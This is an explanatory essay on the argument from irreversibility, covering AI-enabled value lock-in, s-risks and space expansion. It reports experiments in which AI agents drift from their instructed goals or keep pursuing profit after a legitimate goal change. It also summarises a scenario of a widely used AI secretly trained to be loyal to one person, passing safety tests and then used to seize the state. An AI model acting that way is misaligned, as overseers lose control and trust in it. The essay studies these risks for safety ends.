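# Does the permanence of a superintelligent future give special weight to the risk of vast suffering?

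## What is the argument from irreversibility?

The argument from irreversibility is a moral argument against building superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. According to the argument, if people build superintelligence, there is some chance that the result goes terribly wrong across many star systems, with no way back. A human-only future, in which humanity continues and never builds it, may also go wrong, perhaps horribly, but later generations could still put it right. If this contrast holds, it seems to count against superintelligence even when the permanent disaster is unlikely and most superintelligent futures would be good.

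Much of the work on permanence concerns a technology weaker than superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume only AGI and remark that superintelligence does not seem important to their case. This complicates the argument, because a society could renounce superintelligence, keep AGI, and still have the means to make its arrangements permanent.

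### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The argument is about preventing s-risks, short for suffering risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines these as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition does not depend on how long the suffering lasts, and the sufferers may be a tiny minority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but the event would still be an s-risk. It would not be an existential risk, which is a risk that threatens humanity's survival or most of its potential.

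Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some point suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that their suffering alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point lead lives filled mostly with suffering than lives filled mostly with happiness. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

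Permanence enters only with the pan-generational kind. Suppose that in one century six people in ten are miserable, and that in each of the next fifty centuries, with the population unchanged, nine in ten are happy. The bad century is a net suffering outcome, but the history as a whole is not a pan-generational one, because the later happy lives far outnumber the earlier unhappy ones. For the total to come out negative, the misery normally has to go on, and Sotala and Gloor describe a world stuck in conditions where things never get better. (Taken literally, their definition also covers one enormous wretched era followed by a small and happy remnant, since only the count of lives matters.)

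Moral theories differ on the three. A classical utilitarian counts happiness and suffering symmetrically, so that 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. Sotala and Gloor note that a classical utilitarian might therefore accept a period of astronomical suffering if it led to a still larger number of happy lives. But if the balance stays negative over the whole of time, happiness never outweighs the suffering, and they think a classical utilitarian would want to avoid that outcome under all circumstances. Permanence can therefore make suffering unacceptable to someone who would have accepted it as a temporary stage. For someone who already refuses to trade suffering against happiness, permanence matters because the longer the suffering lasts, the more of it there is.

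People who refuse that trade, or accept it only under strict conditions, hold what philosophers call suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness or other goods. On the milder versions, as DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an act that adds to suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Negative utilitarianism is stricter. It holds that, for some forms of suffering, an act that adds none is always preferable to one that adds some, whatever their other effects. Sotala and Gloor list several intuitions that lead people to suffering-focused views. One is that improving the lives of the worst off comes first, and another is that making existing people happy matters more than adding happy people. Some people hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture, and others, in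 the Epicurean and Buddhist traditions, that happiness is the absence of suffering. A person can accept any one of these intuitions without the others. Classical utilitarians and some pluralists reject all suffering-focused views, and hold that creating profoundly good lives can take priority over reducing an improbable risk of suffering.

### What counts as lock-in

Writers on the long-term future call the onset of permanence "lock-in", but they don't all mean the same thing. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia. In a passage that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote, Ord speaks of key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change", which is close to the ordinary meaning of "lock-in".

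Ord's wording gives no clear verdict in some cases until someone specifies whose options count. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such a case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could persist indefinitely. Change would be close to impossible for Stalin's subjects, even though he could open the camps at any time with a single order, because he would never give it. MacAskill regards rulers who could change course but won't as among the central cases that a concept of lock-in ought to cover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the related complaint that it is hard to say what options an agent has if its makers designed it to dislike certain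 changes.

Their own definition of lock-in doesn't depend on whether anyone is able to change the outcome. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards, with only a small set of possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. They judge stability by what an imagined observer would forecast after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course. The rule of the copies of Stalin counts as stable because that observer would confidently predict that they will go on ruling as Stalin did. Human extinction is also a lock-in under this definition, as is the moment when many independent groups leave for the stars in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

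Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that the definition does not distinguish between two cases in which the future is predictable. In one, a rash decision fixes one person's current opinions forever. In the other, a thoughtful society remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to, because it has already reflected a great deal. This difference matters a great deal to the argument from irreversibility, because only the thoughtful society could still correct a mistake if it found one.

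MacAskill calls theirs the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence". An effect has this property if it could easily not have happened, if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. Society can keep changing while such an effect lasts. For example, if either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence is created, its system of government might change dramatically, but which of the two countries it was could still matter in the long run. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between "notable" and lesser uncertainty, so lock-in comes in degrees. A future may therefore be harder to repair than ours but still repairable.

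A future is correctable only if later people have both the power to change its bad features and a fair chance of doing so. Under Stalin and his copies, someone always has that power, but the chance that they will use it to make such changes is close to nil, so the future is not correctable.

### The premises

The argument runs:

1. Advanced AI makes lasting lock-in feasible.
2. Advanced AI makes expansion beyond Earth feasible.
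3. So a bad outcome could be both permanent and vast.
4. Human-only futures stay correctable.
5. Irreversible and extreme losses deserve heavy weight in a decision, even when they are improbable.

Therefore the suffering tail (the unlikely futures that contain extreme suffering) is a strong reason to forgo superintelligence.

Premise 3 does not quite follow from the first two, which cover duration and size but not suffering. DiGiovanni suggests three possible sources of suffering: by-products of large-scale goals, deliberate cruelty by agents with great resources, and natural processes, such as the suffering of wild animals, that a civilisation never bothers to stop. Duration and size must also occur in the same future, which seems plausible because expansion can itself cause lock-in. DiGiovanni points out that if people settle space before reflecting together on their values, the distances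 between the resulting civilisations could leave them much less able to coordinate against s-risks.

Those who defend the early premises mostly do not draw the conclusion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend premise 1 as a claim about feasibility. They argue that, given AGI and the agreement of most of the world's economic and military powers, an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to set one up. MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last this long. Space settlement is one of his mechanisms, so he accepts premise 2 as well. He concludes that we have an obligation to steer the future well. DiGiovanni comes closest to holding all of the first three premises, since he thinks AI may enable both space settlement and the lock-in of values, and that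 the world could enter a lasting state prone to s-risks. His remedies include research into safer AI designs and better coordination between AI laboratories.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks that space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to decrease it, but he does not recommend opposing it. Because many other people care a great deal about humanity's spread into the cosmos, he advises those who want to reduce suffering to let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safety measures. His reason is strategic and does not dispute the moral premises. Pushing for a policy of abstention that most people reject may achieve less than bargaining with them.

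Aguirre (2023) reaches the same conclusion by another route. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* argues that humanity should not build AI that surpasses humans at cognitive tasks in general: "Not now, perhaps not ever." Aguirre wants hard national and international limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run neural networks. He too worries about crossing a threshold irreversibly, but the dangers he lists run from social disruption to permanent human disempowerment or extinction, and his case does not rest on astronomical suffering. He also claims that weaker systems can deliver nearly all the benefits people want from AI. If that is right, forgoing stronger systems would sacrifice little, and the small chance of vast suffering would have much less to outweigh.

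Premise 4 gets less direct defence than the others. Aguirre's image of a gate that humanity can choose to keep closed suggests something like it, though keeping the choice about AI open does not guarantee that everything else stays open. History offers some support, since governments have fallen to invasion, succession crises, new technology and revolt, as recounted by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. But they think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, could be enough for extreme stability, and a human-only future might contain either.

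### Two close relatives

The nearest parallel to premise 5, and to the structure of the whole argument, is a precautionary argument about space travel in *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. It holds that one ought not to perform an action now if the action is effectively irreversible, it carries a risk of catastrophe whose probability is reliably above zero, nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions, and postponing the action forfeits no comparable benefits. The book applies this argument to seeding distant planets with life, founding self-sufficient colonies, and creating vast biological and digital populations.

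Replacing colonisation with superintelligence gives something close to the argument from irreversibility. Premises 1 to 3 bear on whether the step is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, and premise 4 on whether waiting keeps the choice open. *The Case Against The Stars* concludes that humanity should not begin irreversible colonisation now, and should refrain unless and until someone demonstrates robust safeguards against suffering. The same reasoning would support delaying superintelligence. Forgoing it altogether would require a further reason to think that adequate safeguards will never arrive, or that nobody could recognise them if they did.

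The computer scientist Beckers (2017), in *AAAI*, argues from the risk of suffering that humanity should not try to create an AI, and his argument does not depend on lock-in or expansion into space. He claims that an AI could suffer more than all living humans put together. However small the probability, he thinks the amount is so large that the expected suffering far exceeds the expected gain to humanity. Because humanity could certainly avoid this suffering by not building AI, he holds that it would be responsible if the suffering occurred. An AI might be about as likely to enjoy extreme pleasure, but Beckers holds that causing suffering is more blameworthy than causing an equal amount of pleasure is praiseworthy. He concedes that a strict utilitarian could reject this asymmetry.

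If this reasoning works, permanence is unnecessary, because an experiment that goes wrong for a few seconds could produce the decisive harm. But the reasoning probably proves too much. Beckers does not estimate how probable the harm is, and instead relies on its being large enough to matter at almost any probability. The same method would let a great many barely supported possibilities dictate policy. The argument from irreversibility at least relies on specific mechanisms, lock-in and expansion, whose feasibility people can examine.

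The main reply to the argument accepts that these mechanisms could make a disastrous arrangement last, but holds that advanced AI could equally make protections against severe suffering last. Sotala and Gloor accordingly treat superintelligence as a possible cure for s-risks as well as a possible cause. On this view, choosing a human-only future means giving up a chance to rule out such suffering permanently. Permanence therefore increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit of building superintelligence, and does not by itself favour the decision not to build it.

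## How could advanced AI make a society's values permanent?

Every government so far has depended on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could end this dependence. They claim an institution could keep an exact record of its values, staff itself with AI systems that act on them, and defend itself against anyone who wanted to stop it.

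### Storing values in minds

A written constitution records only a little of what its authors wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare it with the Bible, whose authors have influenced the modern world far more than anyone who lived before writing, but who recorded too little of their views for anyone to determine what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI could store much more of this information. The founders of an institution could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI system, until it could judge new ones as they would. If whole-brain emulation (running a digital copy of a particular human brain) became possible, they could even store copies of themselves. Later officials could then consult this record, which could preserve almost any set of values, including respect for democratic votes, reverence for one religion, or obedience to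 whatever a particular group would have wanted.

A stored mind is a long string of digits, and hardware occasionally corrupts digits. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between two checks, and errors in different copies are independent. With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three are corrupted between the same two checks. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. With nine copies, at least five must be corrupted, and the chance is about 126 × 0.01⁵, or one in 80 million, which is about 800 times lower than with five copies.

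Real memory is much more reliable than this. Suppose that each stored bit has a chance of 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day. A bit with no backup would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. If a computer kept five copies of every bit and restored the majority value once a day, a petabyte (about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would have a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without a single error. Somebody would still have to supply electricity and replace worn-out machines, but an institution that survives would do that anyway.

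Computers can also make calculation errors. The remedy is again to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so squaring the number of operations doubles the hardware.

All of this works only if errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building, however many there are. So the institution would have to spread its copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, and replace any it loses. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the record. The three researchers call this part of their case solid, and a good objection to it is hard to find.

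### AI officials and the trouble with learning

Someone has to act on the record, and human officials have their own ambitions. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers or security forces launched a coup or declined to stop one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using AGI for every task that the institution needs to survive, from commanding the army to producing energy. Designers could test these systems in thousands of simulated crises, which is impossible with a human general.

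Lock-in requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this for advanced AI, but lock-in only needs an easier version of the problem than the one that usually worries researchers. The systems don't need to be more capable than humans, and they can be slow and expensive, because an institution without rivals doesn't have to compete. Their values only need to be close to the founders', since some founders might prefer a slightly imperfect copy to an endless series of imperfect human heirs. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failure probably wouldn't bring back ordinary, changeable human politics.

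Learning poses a harder problem. Error correction ensures that a computer stores the right digits and carries out the right operations on them, but it cannot prevent a correct calculation from arriving at a new goal. For example, an AI official whose task is to protect all persons might conclude, after a century of dealing with new kinds of digital mind, that some of them aren't persons. The founders would have been appalled, even though every bit was intact, every computation had run as designed, and all the current backups agreed.

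Whether advanced AI can make a society's values permanent depends on how the AI system stores its goals. If they are in a separate file, the system can learn new facts without changing them. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AGI holds its goals in a similar way, new experience could change them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to control such value drift by taking advantage of the fact that people can copy and restart software:

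- For routine work, the institution could return each system to a well-tested earlier state as often as it liked, so that no system had long to stray.
- Work that takes long experience, such as research, rules out frequent resets. There, copies that had thought about the subject much less could supervise the researcher, and would have to approve every new insight or design.
- For an important decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind, tell them about the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss it. A majority vote among systems with slightly different histories would cancel drift that was merely random.

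The institution would still have to distinguish value drift from a sensible response to new facts. One warning sign would be if an earlier version of the system, given an accurate summary of the later version's reasoning, confidently judged that the reasoning broke a rule the earlier version had treated as absolute. Another would be if the verdict depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. If the copies could not settle a dispute, a cautious institution could choose a tolerable option and permanently keep its systems away from the question. It could even halt philosophy or technological change altogether.

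Voting is the weakest of these protections. In the earlier example, nine copies failed together only once in 80 million checks because they failed independently. But copies of one mind share its blind spots. If a clever but mistaken argument has a 1% chance of persuading the original, and would persuade every copy for the same reason, then nine copies fail as often as one. Presenting the evidence in different ways helps only if some presentations expose the mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it meets an input its testers could not produce. They propose supervising systems whenever such an input appears and using tools that read a system's internal computations, though nobody knows how well such tools will work on AGI.

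Another concern is that the AI officials might be able to suffer. Constantly resetting and stress-testing human minds would be ethically very serious, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open whether an institution that treated AIs this way would itself be a moral catastrophe. They think it may well be possible to design minds that such treatment does not harm. If that is not possible, even an institution with humane laws might cause suffering on an enormous scale among its own staff.

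### Drift in present-day systems

Experiments with today's AI agents give some idea of how goals shift. Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over very long tasks. All the agents tended to drift more from the original goal when the task required them to adapt over a long period and their surroundings pushed them towards something else. This seemed to be partly because the agents increasingly continued whatever pattern they found in their own records.

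Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Each model managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards reducing emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its goal. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and gave its whole history to another model, which managed the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading experiments.

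This finding matters for the proposal to restart uncorrupted copies, because a fresh copy has to learn what has happened since its creation, and a record written by officials who have drifted may pass the drift on. The same study also found the opposite failure, in which a long history can make a system ignore a legitimate change of goal. When the researchers rewrote the instructions halfway through so that the fund was supposed to cut emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit.

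Drift can also come from training. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update themselves from experience, is designed to detect agents that become less safe through ordinary work, without any attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on data they had generated became less safe even when the data contained nothing harmful. It also reports that when agents revised their own working procedures, a step that only combined several answers could make unsafe behaviour more common. This is a concern for a scheme that relies on pooling the judgements of many copies, although an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining the answers helped.

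These experiments show that correct learning can change what an AI system does, but they provide little evidence about how rare such changes could become if a determined institution tried to prevent them. The systems were commercial language models that nobody had designed to stay stable for centuries, and none of them ran under the full set of resets, supervisors and tests.

### Keeping rivals down

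An institution with stable values could still lose a war, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution, whose military and economic power nobody else can contest, and ask whether it could stay dominant. They think it could, because it could produce loyal AI systems until they far outnumbered everybody else. A strike by its human subjects would then not hurt it, and it could watch anyone who might actively harm it.

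In the most extreme form of surveillance, a separate AI system watches each person all the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $90,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Such surveillance would be cheap only if computing became far less expensive or the economy far larger, and they expect both. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the annual cost of watching everyone to $7 trillion.

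A dominant institution could probably manage with less. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for unsettled parts of space where they could do either later. It might not need to censor ideas, since its AI supporters would stay loyal whatever the public thought. The researchers are most uncertain about computer security. A world that runs on one centralised system might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do much less damage in a divided world.

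They say much less about how anyone would gain such power. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview by the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, describes one possible route. Someone secretly trains a widely used AI system to be loyal to them. The system passes its safety tests because the loyalty appears only in particular situations. Once the system runs critical infrastructure, they use it to seize the state. Automated armies and bureaucracies would make such a seizure easier to sustain because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes, leaders who have them can rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters.

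### More ways to fix the future

MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put the AGI in charge, or build all military and police systems to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working systems had not strayed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

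Making a society's values permanent doesn't strictly require a world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and let AI systems enforce it in both, provided that each could verify what the other's military and police systems would obey. Both might welcome such a treaty as a way to avoid war.

Other mechanisms work by changing who holds power and what people want. Death has always limited how long one person's values could dominate, but digital minds do not age, and medicine might eventually stop ageing in humans too. Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects that the vast majority of new beings will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers will be able to choose. A dictatorship might then need no secret police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. Even without a dictatorship, a well-meaning society could end moral progress by designing its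 children to share its values, if that progress depends on new generations growing up without their parents' assumptions.

People might also redesign themselves so that their values could not change. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who chooses to become incapable of doubt, or a party member who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone whose preferences include a wish to keep them would not want to reverse such a change. If enough powerful people made these choices, no later argument could persuade them to change their society's values.

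A milder kind of persistence could arise without anyone's intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, and its advice draws the user back towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile, the values that suit the social environment move at a steady speed v. In the long run the user's values lag behind by

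v × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its estimate, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. With their standard settings for learning (λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), a user whose assistant exerts no pull lags by 20 steps' worth of change. With α at 0.1 the lag doubles to 40 steps, and at 0.5 it is 120. An assistant that never updated would let the gap grow forever.

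They also simulate a sudden, large change in the environment. A population with a weak pull recovers quickly, but one with a strong pull stays badly adapted for the rest of the run. People keep using their assistants throughout because assistant and user still agree, and neither detects that both are badly adapted to the new environment.

Much of what the model shows is built into its equations, which include the backward pull and treat adapting to the environment as an improvement. If the assistant keeps updating and the environment changes steadily, users eventually follow, so the model mostly describes a delay. But a population that is slow to change its values would give other forms of lock-in more time to take hold.

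MacAskill adds reasons to expect fewer disruptions from outside. New technologies have often upset old regimes, but no more would arrive at technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything they can. Conquest might also end, because if a settled star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it can keep it for good. The first division of the stars, whether by a race, an auction or some formal scheme, would then largely determine who held power from then on.

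The people who start such a process don't need to have all these technologies. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. In that time they develop the means to keep it for another 20 years, and in those 20 the means to keep it for another 40. Because they extend their rule faster than it runs out, it becomes permanent. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last good opportunity to prevent lock-in could therefore come long before anyone can build an institution that lasts a million years. He thinks the American founders might turn out to have achieved it, if the United States were to win the race to superintelligence and build liberal ideas into the institutions that followed.

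### Feasible, but how likely?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that values could stay fixed in a civilisation that remains on Earth for millions of years. Such a civilisation could stagnate completely, and if it were willing to give up growth and new technology, it could avoid most of the experiences that change values. They are less sure about the loyalty of AI systems than about storage or defence. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to remove, though they admit they cannot identify and exclude every source. They assign a probability of at least 20% that values could be kept fixed for a trillion years, and judge it more likely than not if one leaves aside the chance of meeting aliens. These figures are their own judgements and do not come from a model or a record of past cases.

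Even if somebody could make a society's values permanent, whether anyone will depends partly on what they would have to give up. Rulers who could keep their values only by forbidding all new ideas might prefer to accept some drift. However, a society with AGI could be extremely rich, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would make stability easier to afford. People might also find it hard not to want stability, because if AI speeds up politics and war as much as research, staying safe for even one ordinary lifetime may require institutions much more stable than today's. Once people have those institutions, making them last longer may take little extra effort.

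Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also offer a simple statistical reason to expect some lock-in eventually. If society has a one in 1,000 chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, its chance of avoiding this for 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. This assumes that the annual chance stays the same, but a society that understood the danger might lower that chance. They would reply that making lock-in permanently unlikely is itself a way of stabilising the future. The calculation also doesn't show whether the final state would be good.

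MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, with most of the fall coming from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If it falls by a third, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) falls by about 18%, so even on his view, most of the uncertainty about how well things will go would remain in 2100. His estimate depends on fast AI progress. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, begins within ten years. He says he is not very confident that the events he describes will happen.

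### Would competition or moral progress undo it?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) disputes an earlier version of the case, made in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The book put much weight on the fact that AI systems never need to die. Hanson replies that immortality doesn't make a being powerful or keep it from changing. Many immortal beings could compete forever without any of them taking over. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, and their values change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely, but people keep altering it and it "rots". He thinks the takeover MacAskill fears could happen only if one AI system very suddenly outgrew everybody else, and he doubts that this will happen.

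Hanson is right that immortality is not enough, but the fuller case doesn't rest on it alone. *AGI and Lock-in* includes resets, supervisors and tests because an immortal system might change. Old software fails largely because people edit it or because everything around it changes, and a dominant institution could prevent both if it was prepared to stagnate. Hanson's doubts about a takeover are harder to dismiss. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume dominance. MacAskill gives reasons to expect it, mainly that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. That need not involve a single AI system, but it does require very fast progress.

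Without a dominant power, competition might keep values changing. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would simply fight, with natural selection determining the outcome. Two of the mechanisms above partly answer this. The rivals might agree to a treaty that AI systems enforce, or defence might become so easy that nobody could conquer anyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that competition may stop favouring some values over others. An AI system whose goal is to build temples can be as good at engineering and war as one whose goal is to build hospitals, provided both put winning first. The original distribution of values could then survive a long contest. None of this guarantees stability, and the case for lock-in is least developed for a world with several powers.

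Hanson also thinks lock-in is more likely to come from attempts to control competition. MacAskill proposed a long period of reflection before humanity did anything irreversible, with enough central authority to keep the peace and preserve a variety of values. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to do this could also fix its own values in place. The objection applies equally to any world body that could prevent everyone from building superintelligence, though such a body would presumably need less power than one that regulated cultural change.

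Moral reflection might also undo lock-in. Perhaps all intelligent beings who think hard enough about ethics reach similar conclusions, either because there are moral truths to discover or because very different agents benefit from cooperating. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that if so, it would not be feasible to stabilise many different sets of values among institutions that pursue philosophy seriously. Only an institution that refused to investigate certain questions could keep its original values.

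This concession is of limited comfort to anyone worried about permanent suffering. A regime that depends on cruelty, or on ignoring the pain of some group of beings, has a motive to forbid the arguments that would persuade it to stop. MacAskill notes that a dictator need never hear an opposing view, and that people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Convergence would therefore protect the future mainly where those in power were already willing to reflect on their values, and only if the values everyone converged on gave weight to suffering.

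### A ban on superintelligence would leave AGI

The argument that AI could lock in a society's values requires only AGI, so a treaty that banned superintelligence but permitted AGI would still leave lock-in possible. If there are enough of them, human-level systems can store and interpret values, replace disloyal officials, and monitor a population.

Such a ban might help a regime that wanted to last forever. The regime's AI supervisors can reliably check other systems only if those systems are not much more capable than the supervisors, so a regime that feared being outwitted might prohibit superior AI. A world without superintelligence could therefore be one in which a dominant institution has removed the most likely means of its overthrow.

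Even so, a ban on superintelligence could make lock-in less likely, because some of MacAskill's mechanisms depend on the speed that superintelligence would bring. Without an intelligence explosion, one country would find it harder to turn a small lead into dominance, technological maturity would probably be much further off, and other societies would have more time to notice and resist a regime that was trying to make itself permanent. But people who reject superintelligence because they fear a permanent bad future would also need rules for AGI, especially for its use in armies, police forces and governments.

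## How large could a bad future become, and how long could it last?

A regime that fixed its values for good might still do harm on a small scale. Suppose it keeps a thousand prisoners in torment at any one time, with no hope of rescue, for a million years, far longer than any institution has lasted. This adds up to a billion years of individual suffering, while the eight billion people alive today together live through eight billion years of experience every year. Conversely, harm could be vast but temporary if a civilisation filled a galaxy with minds, discovered after ten years that many of them were in agony, and stopped. That could easily be the worst thing that ever happened, even though the civilisation had corrected it.

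The argument from irreversibility depends on the future being both vast and lasting. Estimates of how far a civilisation could spread are based on astronomy and engineering, and others can check them. There is much less evidence for estimates of how long a bad state would last.

### Sending machines to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how people could reach other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when older civilisations would have had plenty of time to spread. So they looked for a method that breaks no known law of physics and uses only machines that future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task.

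The project starts on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. Automated machinery uses the power to mine rock, launch it into orbit around the sun and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back to the mines. More power means faster mining, so growth is exponential. If turning rock into a working collector takes five years, the machines use up the planet in about 31 years, and most of it in the last four. By then they have built a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the sun that captures much of its light.

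The swarm powers launchers that fire probes straight at every galaxy in reach, with spares in case some hit dust. Most of a probe's mass is a rocket for slowing down on arrival. The probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself from local material, and sends further copies to the other stars of that galaxy. The table shows how many galaxies the probes could reach, and how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to launching them.

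| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title is therefore the longest time for the light replicator, and the time depends heavily on the replicator's weight. Armstrong and Sandberg base the 30 grams on examples from nature, such as a one-gram acorn, which can build a tree from sunlight and soil. The 500 tonnes come from a detailed design that an engineer published in 1980. But even the 11,400 years for the heavier replicator is short compared with journeys that last billions of years, so the conclusion that energy is no obstacle still holds. They don't predict that anyone will choose to do it.

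Sotala and Gloor cite this work for the claim that humanity could settle "tens of millions of galaxies", which is lower than even the slowest case in the table. No step requires superintelligence. The replicator needs only an AI system good enough to run a factory, so giving up superintelligence would not by itself confine people to one planet.

### Where expansion stops

The expansion of space is speeding up, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth now to reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today. Astronomers can see matter that is now up to 46.4 billion light-years away. The reachable sphere therefore has (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the volume of the visible one, which fits Ord's statement that humanity could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies it can see. That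 share keeps shrinking. In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies held together by gravity will lose all contact with the others, leaving the Milky Way with only the 54 other galaxies in its group.

These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" keeps accelerating the expansion. Ord warns that this isn't settled, and that the limits may not apply if the acceleration doesn't continue. Under the same model, the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched the light from a galaxy), which corresponds to roughly the same distance as Ord's figure. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field lie beyond this boundary.

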